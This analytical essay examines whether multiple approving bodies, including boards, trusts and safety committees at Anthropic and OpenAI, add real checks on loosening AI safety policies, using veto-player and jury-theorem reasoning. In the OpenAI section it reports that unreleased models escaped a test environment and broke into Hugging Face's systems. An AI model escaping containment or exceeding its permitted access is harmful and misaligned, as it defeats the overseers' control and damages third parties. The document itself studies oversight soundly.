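The formula treats q as fixed, but people may behave differently when others also have to sign. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could mean less security. He gave three reasons: a common error can affect every guard, people may do less because they expect someone else to do the work ("social shirking"), and people may take more risks because they feel protected ("overcompensation").

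An approving body might shirk by skimming a risk report, assuming the safety committee has read it closely. Management might overcompensate by sending the board a draft despite its own doubts, expecting the trust to catch any problem.

A little shirking matters much more when the bodies are alike. Suppose a company goes from one approving body to three, and each then pays less attention. If the three are independent, q has to rise from 40% to about 74% before the company is worse off than with one body. That threshold falls to 59% at c = 0.5 and to only 43.5% at c = 0.9, where a small loss of attention cancels the benefit of two extra signatures.

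Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common errors. But those results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how guards behave. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that the arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. Adding guards might still improve security a great deal, as Sagan acknowledged.

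Requiring unanimity can also change how conscientious people vote. Suppose a release is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and three bodies each assess it with 70% accuracy. If one body's assessment points to danger, the chance that the release is safe falls to 30%. But that body's vote matters only if the other two approve, because otherwise the release is already blocked. If the other two approve based on their own assessments, then two of the three assessments favour the release, and the chance that it is safe is 70%. A body that would accept a 70% chance of safety therefore votes yes, even though its own assessment points to danger.

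If all three bodies reason like this, each can learn little from the others' approvals. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that when jurors reason this way, requiring unanimity can lead to many wrong convictions as well as many wrong acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows. Under a unanimity rule, that chance never approaches zero, however large the jury, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

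The result assumes that jurors vote once without talking to each other. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) allows for limited discussion or for mistrials. Under fairly general conditions, jurors can then do best by voting honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Coughlan's version seems closer to the case of a board and a trust, which can talk to each other and whose management can revise a rejected proposal. But his version requires members to mention their doubts. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen said that unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as much as some people had thought.

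Discussion can also raise c, because one confident speaker may persuade everybody. In capital cases, the Sanhedrin's junior judges voted first so that they would not defer to their seniors. A company could get some of the same benefit by asking each body to write down its assessment before hearing the others' views.

### What alike bodies can still catch

A second body with the same beliefs and aims as the first can still catch mistakes, much as a similar second chamber can correct a bill. In the sports club where the four signatories were family, the treasurer's wife would have noticed an extra zero on the cheque, though she would not have questioned the price of the roof.

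The formula is consistent with this if c is low for that kind of mistake. Suppose c is 0.1 for slips, such as a wrong figure in an amendment, and 0.9 for errors of belief, such as expecting a rival to release a similar model sooner than it will. With q = 0.4, the second body would stop 54% of the harmful slips that the first missed, but only 6% of the errors of belief.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the 1986 software experiment with 48 AI-written programs and shows a similar contrast. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Yet having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

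Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting was good at removing one program's unusual mistakes but much less effective against mistakes that many programs made. Many programs, for example, drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contained them. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, almost as often as most of the faulty single programs.

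A signature also leaves a record, and members may read a report more carefully if a court or a journalist could later ask why they approved it. If this lowers q from 0.4 to 0.3, two bodies with c = 0.9 would let through 27.9% of harmful loosenings instead of 37.6%. That is an improvement of 9.7 percentage points, compared with the 2.4 points gained by adding the second signature when q is 0.4. But a company could create such a record without giving anyone a veto, by publishing the written advice of a body that it only consults.

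### The good changes that a veto blocks

Every approving body will also refuse some changes it should accept. If each one approves 90% of good changes, the same formula applies with 0.9 in place of 0.4.

| Approving bodies | Harmful changes that pass | Good changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 90% |
| Two, c = 0.9 | 37.6% | 89.1% |
| Three, c = 0.9 | 36.6% | 88.3% |
| Two, independent | 16% | 81% |
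| Three, independent | 6.4% | 72.9% |

Whether the extra protection justifies blocking more good proposals depends on how many proposals are harmful and how much damage they do. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, a second independent body stops 24 harmful changes and blocks 81 good ones. Adding it is worthwhile if a harmful change does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as losing a good one. A third independent body stops about ten more harmful changes and blocks 73 more good ones, which raises the threshold to 7.6 times.

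With c = 0.9, a second body stops only 2.4 harmful changes and blocks 8.1 good ones. The ratio is the same as for an independent body, because similarity between the two bodies reduces both numbers by the same proportion. But the second body takes as much time as an independent one would, and its presence may still make the first less careful. These drawbacks are the main argument against adding a body that nearly always agrees with the first.

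Even a third or fourth independent signature could be worthwhile when a loosening could contribute to a catastrophe, because the damage may be thousands of times greater than the loss from blocking a good change. The extra signatures may not be worthwhile when the proposal only corrects a badly chosen threshold. A company can block fewer good changes by requiring extra signatures only for the most dangerous kinds of loosening.

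Some of the good changes that a veto blocks would make rules stricter. If a new test reveals a danger and three independent bodies must all approve a stricter rule, each with a 90% chance of approving it, the rule fails more than a quarter of the time. The Sanhedrin avoided this kind of problem by making acquittal easier than conviction. It could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict, and judges could change their votes only towards acquittal.

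A company could likewise require consent from all the bodies to loosen its safety framework, but from only one to tighten it. Undoing a mistaken tightening would then require all of them to agree. The company could limit that problem by letting a tightening take effect at once but expire after a few months unless a second body confirms it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a tightening, since management could combine a stricter rule on one risk with a looser rule on another in the same amendment.

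## Anthropic: the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the safety and risk committee

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 and announced on November 20 that it had completed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers got a claim on profits but little control, because two special shares largely determine who sits on the board. The seven founders hold one through a joint company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other.

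### Who chooses whom

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes most of the arrangement. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) adds details from the final prospectus.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the seven directors | The founders, who hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | Ordinary shareholders, if most founders can't agree |
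| Four of the seven directors | The trust | One seat needs an additional approval |
| The five trustees | The existing trustees, by majority vote | The company, by consultation |
| The safety and risk committee | The board | Both current members hold seats that the trust fills |

The founders' control does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep, but it can end. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that their special share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no such limit.

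The listing also gave the founders control of another board seat. Investors with preferred shares used to elect one director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That seat is now filled by the general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

One of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If whoever holds that approval refused the trust's candidates, the trust could freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

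Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. They consult the company when choosing a new trustee, as Anthropic said when Ben Bernanke joined. Zinner reports that they must also notify the board's nominating committee in advance. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its CEO, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL. Consultation and advance notice don't let her veto a candidate, but they give management a chance to argue against one before the trustees vote.

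If we trace the appointments back, the two members of the safety and risk committee lead to the trust, and the trust leads to earlier trustees, whom the founders helped to choose. The founders' influence is weakening as trustees change. Of the four trustees in October 2026, at least two, Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined that year. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic announced in January, was no longer among the four whom Lichtenberg listed. This turnover also leaves the trust with members who have had little time to learn how the company works and so depend more on what it tells them.

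### What needs the trust's consent

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on ordinary Risk Reports and the releases they support. Sharma adds that the board's safety and risk committee helps oversee model safety, but does not mention a right to refuse, so the committee does not count as a veto player.

The trust has gained rights in 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, from April 29, gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, veto the choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings. Before the listing, the company also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops suggests that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

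The trust's most important veto is over Risk Reports that rely heavily on the argument about competitors' models. But management could avoid needing the trust's approval by rewriting the report to rely on the company's own safeguards, which would return the decision to the CEO and the officer. Sharma says investors should ask who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it goes ahead.

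A second way around this veto is to change the policy. The CEO and the officer can propose an amendment, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust. On paper, if the trust refused to approve a Risk Report, the CEO, the officer and the board could therefore remove the requirement for the trust's approval without its consent.

Such an amendment would embarrass Anthropic, because the company publishes each new version of the policy with a marked-up comparison and outsiders would see that it had removed a veto. The trust could also dismiss the directors it had elected, but not in time to stop a release they approved on the same day as the amendment.

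### The February 2026 change

Anthropic ended its unilateral commitment to hold back dangerous models on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. This is the most important loosening of the policy so far. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version's Risk Reports let Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even while Anthropic itself proceeds.

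Since 2023, amendments have required the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first. The February change therefore needed the board's agreement but not the trust's. Its adoption is no evidence that the trustees supported or opposed it.

The directors the trust had elected could not have blocked it by themselves either, because they held at most half of the filled seats at the time. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors had become a majority until April, when Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of Novartis, joined the board. That majority ended in May, when Jay Kreps, another director in a trust seat, resigned, and loops reported in early October that the trust had still not replaced him.

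Anthropic justified the change partly by pointing to less careful competitors, and the same version gave the trust a veto over Risk Reports that rest on a similar comparison. Oddly, the trust can therefore veto some decisions that apply the principle, although it had no veto over adopting it.

The trust received its new rights over outside reviews two months later. These may have been a concession to trustees who had objected in February, like the concessions German governments made to the opposition before a vote. Or management may have come up with the idea without any pressure from the trustees. Determining which happened would require the trust's advice from February and the earlier drafts of the policy.

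### The five checks

The next table uses the scoring sheet from the section on likeness. The first column of scores compares the board with management, because a policy change needs the consent of both. The second compares the trust with the board, for Risk Reports that both must approve.

| Check | Board and management | Trust and board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointers | 2 | 2 |
| Shared members | 1 | 0 |
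| Money | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Information | 1 | 1 |
| Culture | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| **Total** | **5 to 8** | **3 to 7** |

**Appointers.** The trust and the board get the maximum of 2 points under the sheet's rules because the trust elects most of the board. The board and management also get 2 points because the board hires the CEO, and the CEO, as a founder, helps choose three of the directors.

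None of the four trustees is also a director. The CEO and the president both sit on the board, but with only two of its seven votes, they can't pass anything on their own.

**Money** is the best evidence that the trust is different. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, while each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The trust gets its upper score if management controls the trust's budget, and the board gets its upper score if most of the outside directors also own shares.

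But the trustees have a less obvious connection to the founders and the company, through donations their employers might receive. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would be roughly $110 billion in total at the offer price. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $70 billion into its own Public Benefit Fund. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Bernanke works at the Brookings Institution and Stubbs at Harvard. All four organisations are of a kind that accepts large donations. The trustees may not think about this when they vote, but the judge in the Oracle case would probably have wanted to know about any grants. A rule barring the founders and the fund from giving money to a trustee's employer would remove the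 doubt, though it might discourage some good candidates.

The trust can ask for an outside review, but it still gets most of its information from the company. The competitor argument makes this problem worse because it depends on what other developers' models can do and what those developers will release next. Outside reviewers can check Anthropic's own tests more easily than its predictions about rivals. If management wrongly predicts that a rival will soon release a dangerous model, the board and the trust may both believe it.

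**Culture.** The trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and the directors include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Their views on AI may vary less than their careers. Someone who thought no company should be building more powerful models would probably not agree to help govern one that does, and Anthropic would be unlikely to welcome that person in the consultation. The range is 0 to 2 because the trustees have said little in public about when to accept the competitor argument.

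Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes a related criticism, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The registration statement lists AI safety among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but judging by Lichtenberg's descriptions, none of the four works mainly on it. Stubbs comes closest to a technical reviewer, since he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government on national security. Trustees without technical training can still ask whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but they are less likely to notice if the company ran the wrong test.

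The trust would count as a separate veto with a total of 3 and as the same veto as the board with a total of 7. The whole difference comes from who controls the trust's budget and how the trustees think about competition. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement, so an analyst can look there for who controls the budget. The trustees' views on competition are harder to establish, though their earlier writing and interviews might help.

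### Why the trust may be stricter than the directors it elects

The trust elects a majority of the board, which the scoring sheet counts as a sign that the two bodies are alike. But their voting rules could lead them to different decisions even if the trustees and the directors they chose agreed on everything.

Suppose each director and trustee would approve a model's release only if its chance of causing a severe accident is below a personal limit. In this invented example, the three directors the founders elect have limits of 5%, 4% and 4%. The four directors the trust elects have limits of 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%, and the four trustees have the same limits as those four directors.

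If the risk is 2.5%, the three founder-elected directors and the most permissive of the trust's directors vote to release, so the board approves by four votes to three. Only one of the four trustees would approve, so the trust refuses, even though it chose most of the board and chose people who think exactly as it does.

The founders' three directors need only one more vote to approve a release. The trust's directors can stop it only if all four refuse, so the board will accept as much risk as the most permissive of the four, which is 3%. If the trust needs three votes out of four, its limit is 2%. The trust's veto therefore stops releases with a risk between 2% and 3%.

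An empty board seat widens the difference. Under the charter that loops describes, the CEO breaks ties on the board unless he has a conflict of interest. With one of the trust's seats vacant, a release with a risk of 3.5% would split the directors three to three, and the CEO could approve it. The board's limit rises to 4%, no matter which of the trust's directors is missing. So a vacancy that the trust has left open for months takes away much of its influence on the board, and loops urges the trust to fill the seat.

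A vacancy on the trust itself can instead make a report easier to block. With five trustees, three must refuse to block it, but with four, two are enough if approval still takes three votes.

The example assumes that the founders' directors are the most permissive, which is uncertain. The founders have the most money at stake, but they started the company because of concerns about safety, and management paused the general release of advanced models in November 2026. According to KSL, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its registration statement. If they are stricter than the trustees, the trust's veto adds nothing for now, because they would never propose what the trust would refuse. The veto would become useful if less cautious people replaced the founders.

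### Counting the vetoes

| Decision | Whose consent it needs | Vetoes on paper | Likely real vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2 | 1, perhaps 2 |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' risk | CEO, officer, board and trust | 4 | 2, but between 1 and 3 |
| The choice of outside reviewers | Management and trust | 2 | 2, perhaps 1 |
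| A change to the policy | CEO, officer and board; the company consults the trust | 3 | 1, perhaps 2 |

The officer is an employee who ultimately answers to the CEO, so the two probably amount to one veto on most decisions. An officer willing to resign would be a second veto. Anthropic's policy forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the safety framework, which may make refusing a little easier for the officer.

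In the example above, the board's position on a Risk Report whose argument relies on competitors lies between those of management and the trust. The board would accept any report that both of them accept, so there are only two separate vetoes. There is only one if the trustees accept whatever management believes about its rivals. There could be three if the report raised several issues at once and the board cared more than the trust about one of them, such as legal liability.

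The estimate for policy changes is lower because the trust has no veto, and the directors it elects can't block a change on their own while one of their four seats is empty. Razavi or a founder could still vote against the CEO. If all four seats were filled and those directors voted together, the board would be a real second veto.

At the illustrative error rate of 40% from the previous section, a mid-range score of 5 means that the trust, by refusing to sign, would stop between 18% and 42% of the harmful releases that the board had let through. Across the whole range of scores, the figure could be as low as 3% or as high as 54%. These figures apply only to the one kind of Risk Report that requires the trust's signature, and only if management neither rewrites the report nor amends the policy.

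The same method suggests that the safety and risk committee could be more useful than it is now. Narasimhan and Liddell have two of the board's seven votes. If a release needed the committee's approval, either could block it alone.

### Critics and defenders

In the trust's defence, Anthropic never designed it to approve releases. The company originally wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. The trust would concentrate on extreme events and long-range issues, for example by making sure that the company's leaders had incentives to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trust chooses good directors, it may prevent many bad proposals that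 a count of vetoes would miss.

Sharma calls the right to elect a board majority "substantial institutional power". Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

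Anthropic's legal form also gives directors more freedom to refuse. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's high offer whatever they thought of him, and that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's directors can turn down a profitable release without failing in their duty to shareholders, though they don't have to. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

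Delaying a release would be expensive, though Anthropic can afford it. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the year after September 2026. If those payments are spread evenly, a three-month delay would mean paying nearly $18 billion while earning less than planned. That is about 15% of the $117 billion the company expects to net from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. A trustee who refuses a release will therefore hear that the delay is expensive, but probably not that it will bankrupt the company.

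Critics also point out that others can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can do so if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that let them vote only on limited matters. An override weakens the trust's veto most when the trust is most isolated, which may be when a veto matters. A company might still want an override, because Ganghof and Eppner's study of second legislative chambers suggests that institutions that block too much tend to lose their powers altogether.

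An override could also guard against bad decisions by the trustees. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker then owned by Unilever, was "an ill-considered arrangement" because its members could do great damage and nobody could easily remove them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and hold no shares, so they would not lose money if they made a terrible decision. An override that requires both founders and employees to agree seems a reasonable safeguard, provided the employees are willing to disagree with the founders. Many employees may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed.

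Outsiders can do little to defend the trust. According to Sharma, shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general voting rights, so they may not qualify. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. If management and the founders ignored the trust, the trustees would probably have to go to court themselves.

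The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, assesses its progress on five goals and ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trust. The commentary lets the trustees regularly tell readers where they disagree with the company's account of itself. They could use it to list the Risk Reports that came to them for approval, the changes they asked for and the advice the board rejected.

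## OpenAI: the foundation board, the company board and the Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the whole business, so the employees and investors who forced his return could not vote on its members. According to Inside Philanthropy, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, is the only member of that board who still has a seat.

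An analyst could reasonably have counted that board as a separate veto player, since it was willing to oppose management on the most important decision a board makes. A few days later, most of its members were new. Directors who disagree with management can protect a policy only while they keep their seats, and these directors' formal powers did not ensure that they kept theirs.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. Delaying a model also threatens employees and investors much less than removing a popular chief executive, so directors who refuse a release might well keep their seats.

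### The structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that include these from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
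- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, and within a year a second foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

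Shareholders as well as the foundation can remove the company's directors. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign for non-profit control of OpenAI, points out that they can do so by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This probably poses little threat to the foundation's control for now. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes follow shares, the other shareholders could reach two thirds without the foundation only if Microsoft and nearly all the rest voted together. Even then, the foundation would choose the replacements.

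Under the mission-only rule, the company's directors are freer to refuse than Anthropic's directors, who must also weigh shareholders' interests. The rule doesn't create a second opinion, because it gives the company's directors the same aim as the foundation's, but it could make both boards stricter.

How much stricter this is depends on what the directors think the mission requires. The rule excludes shareholders' interests as a motive, but a director who believes that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals can still approve a hasty release for that reason.

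### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors and says that all of them except Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it does this to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". The next table adds the three directors OpenAI announced in July and September 2026.

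| Director | Foundation board | Company board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Member | Non-voting observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Member | Non-voting observer | Member |
| Adam D'Angelo | Member | Member | Member |
| Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Members | Members | Joined in 2024, probably still members |
| Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince | Members | Members | No known current role |

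If nobody has left, the foundation's board has 11 members, nine of whom make up the entire board of the company. Taylor chairs both.

The company needs the foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including changing the mission, selling the business and amending the company's governance guidelines. Formally, either board can veto these decisions. But nine directors sit on both boards, and six of them are enough for a majority on each, so the foundation is unlikely to refuse what the company's board has accepted. The six kinds of decision do not include changes to the safety framework.

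Shared directors have separate legal duties on each board, and the attorneys general require them to take yearly training on keeping those duties apart. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. Not For Private Gain warned that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire them would mean nothing. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

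### The second seat

The attorneys general evidently saw the overlap as a problem, since they both asked for a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had still not named one. It had instead added two bank CEOs to both boards in July, Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Vince of BNY. Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that they brought Wall Street experience ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

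On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

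The appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two foundation directors not sit on the company's board, as described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's slightly different wording requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the non-profit) besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, and one of the shared directors should have left the company's board. That would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer did, though a newcomer who has never sat on the company's board may be more independent than a director who has left it.

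Christiano's views are unusually clear for a director. *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes his statement that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Given these views, he is probably stricter than most of the board.

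Christiano's appointment is also a counterexample to the idea that people always appoint those who agree with them. When he joined, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. They may have wanted a critic, or they may have needed a credible name seven weeks after a serious incident and seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline. Their reason matters for who fills his seat next, because the memorandum requires OpenAI to notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but not before it changes the committee's members.

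### What the committee can refuse

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman as one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the board gave the committee wider powers in a written resolution, Kolter became chair, and Altman left the committee. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

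The memorandum describes the committee's power both as a power to halt a release and as an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The foundation and the company were to put the approval right into a contract. Only that right would require the company to wait for the committee's decision before a release. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution of September 2024, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval.

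The difference affects how much Christiano's vote matters. Suppose the committee has the five members in the table and decides by majority, and he and Kolter are the strictest of them. The other three are shared directors.

If the committee has to approve a release, approval took three of four votes before Christiano joined and takes three of five now. The three shared directors could supply those votes then and still can. Kolter previously needed one of them to help him block a release, and he and Christiano together still need one. Christiano's arrival therefore affects the outcome only if he persuades other members.

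If the committee has to vote to halt a release, Kolter previously needed two of the three shared directors to reach a majority of three. With Christiano's vote, he now needs only one, so the committee has become stricter. The two foundation-only directors cannot stop a release by themselves in either case.

### Two formal delays

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

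The testimony is more informative than a clean record of approvals would be, because it shows that the committee made management wait when management was presumably ready to go ahead. The mention of a final review also suggests that releases normally wait for the committee, so its power works as an approval right in practice, regardless of the contract's terms. Most of the members who were willing to ask for a delay were probably also directors of the company, so serving on both bodies had not made them passive.

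It is harder to judge how much the two delays protected anyone, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models they affected, how long they lasted or whether the committee asked for stronger safeguards. A week's wait for a missing test, for example, would be weak evidence that the committee wants something different from management. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays barely inconvenienced them.

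### Staff, budget and information

The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Taylor, its chair, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

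The foundation could demand more resources. Under the memorandum, the company must give it the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This is a stronger right than most oversight bodies have, but nearly all the directors who would have to use it against the company also sit on the company's board.

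Kolter has good formal access to information. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors regularly get, plus anything else they get on safety and security. Both he and Christiano can also understand a technical report without help. But neither this access nor their expertise helps if a problem never reaches the company's board.

The supply of information inside the company may also have become less reliable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

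The same month, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees had noticed related activity as early as May, and in late June those who looked into it advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs.

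The committee's power over releases was of little use here, because the models did the damage before anyone proposed to release them. Its mandate also covers how the company develops models, so it could have asked for safer testing. But it would first have had to learn of the problem, and management itself did not understand how serious it was.

Afterwards OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation. This is a normal task for such a committee, but an awkward one, because a thorough investigation would have to cover what the committee itself had known. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of August 18, describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. It does not mention the committee, so management may have ordered the pauses on its own. OpenAI restarted the large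 run on August 28, and the committee's part in that decision is not public either.

### Who approves changes to the framework

The *Preparedness Framework* leaves amendments to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The internal Safety Advisory Group first makes a recommendation but "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision after the fact.

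Under this procedure, an amendment to the framework has one veto player. There is a second only if the amendment counts as an action "relating to safety and security" under the unpublished contract. It would be odd if it didn't, since the framework is the company's main safety policy. But the framework predates the contract, and OpenAI has not updated it to mention the committee's new rights or even that there are two boards.

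The latest version dates from April 2025 and names no approver. If OpenAI followed the procedure in that version, Altman or his delegate made the final decision. Some of the changes loosened the framework. For example, OpenAI removed the risk of persuasion from it and now handles that risk through other policies.

The same version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The conditions are sensible, but the framework does not require anyone besides the chief executive to agree that OpenAI has met them. Anthropic requires its board and trust to agree when a Risk Report relies heavily on this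 kind of argument.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called the rules for training a work in progress. As of November 9, the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page did not include a new framework.

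OpenAI made important decisions without waiting for an updated Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version tells OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" abilities until it has specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and itself described the necessary safeguards. OpenAI has since released the model.

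The new safeguards may be stricter than anything a revised framework would have contained, but OpenAI still settled the rules for its most dangerous model without amending the framework. As in Tsebelis's example of the French decrees, a second procedure was available, so the number of approvals an amendment needs did not matter.

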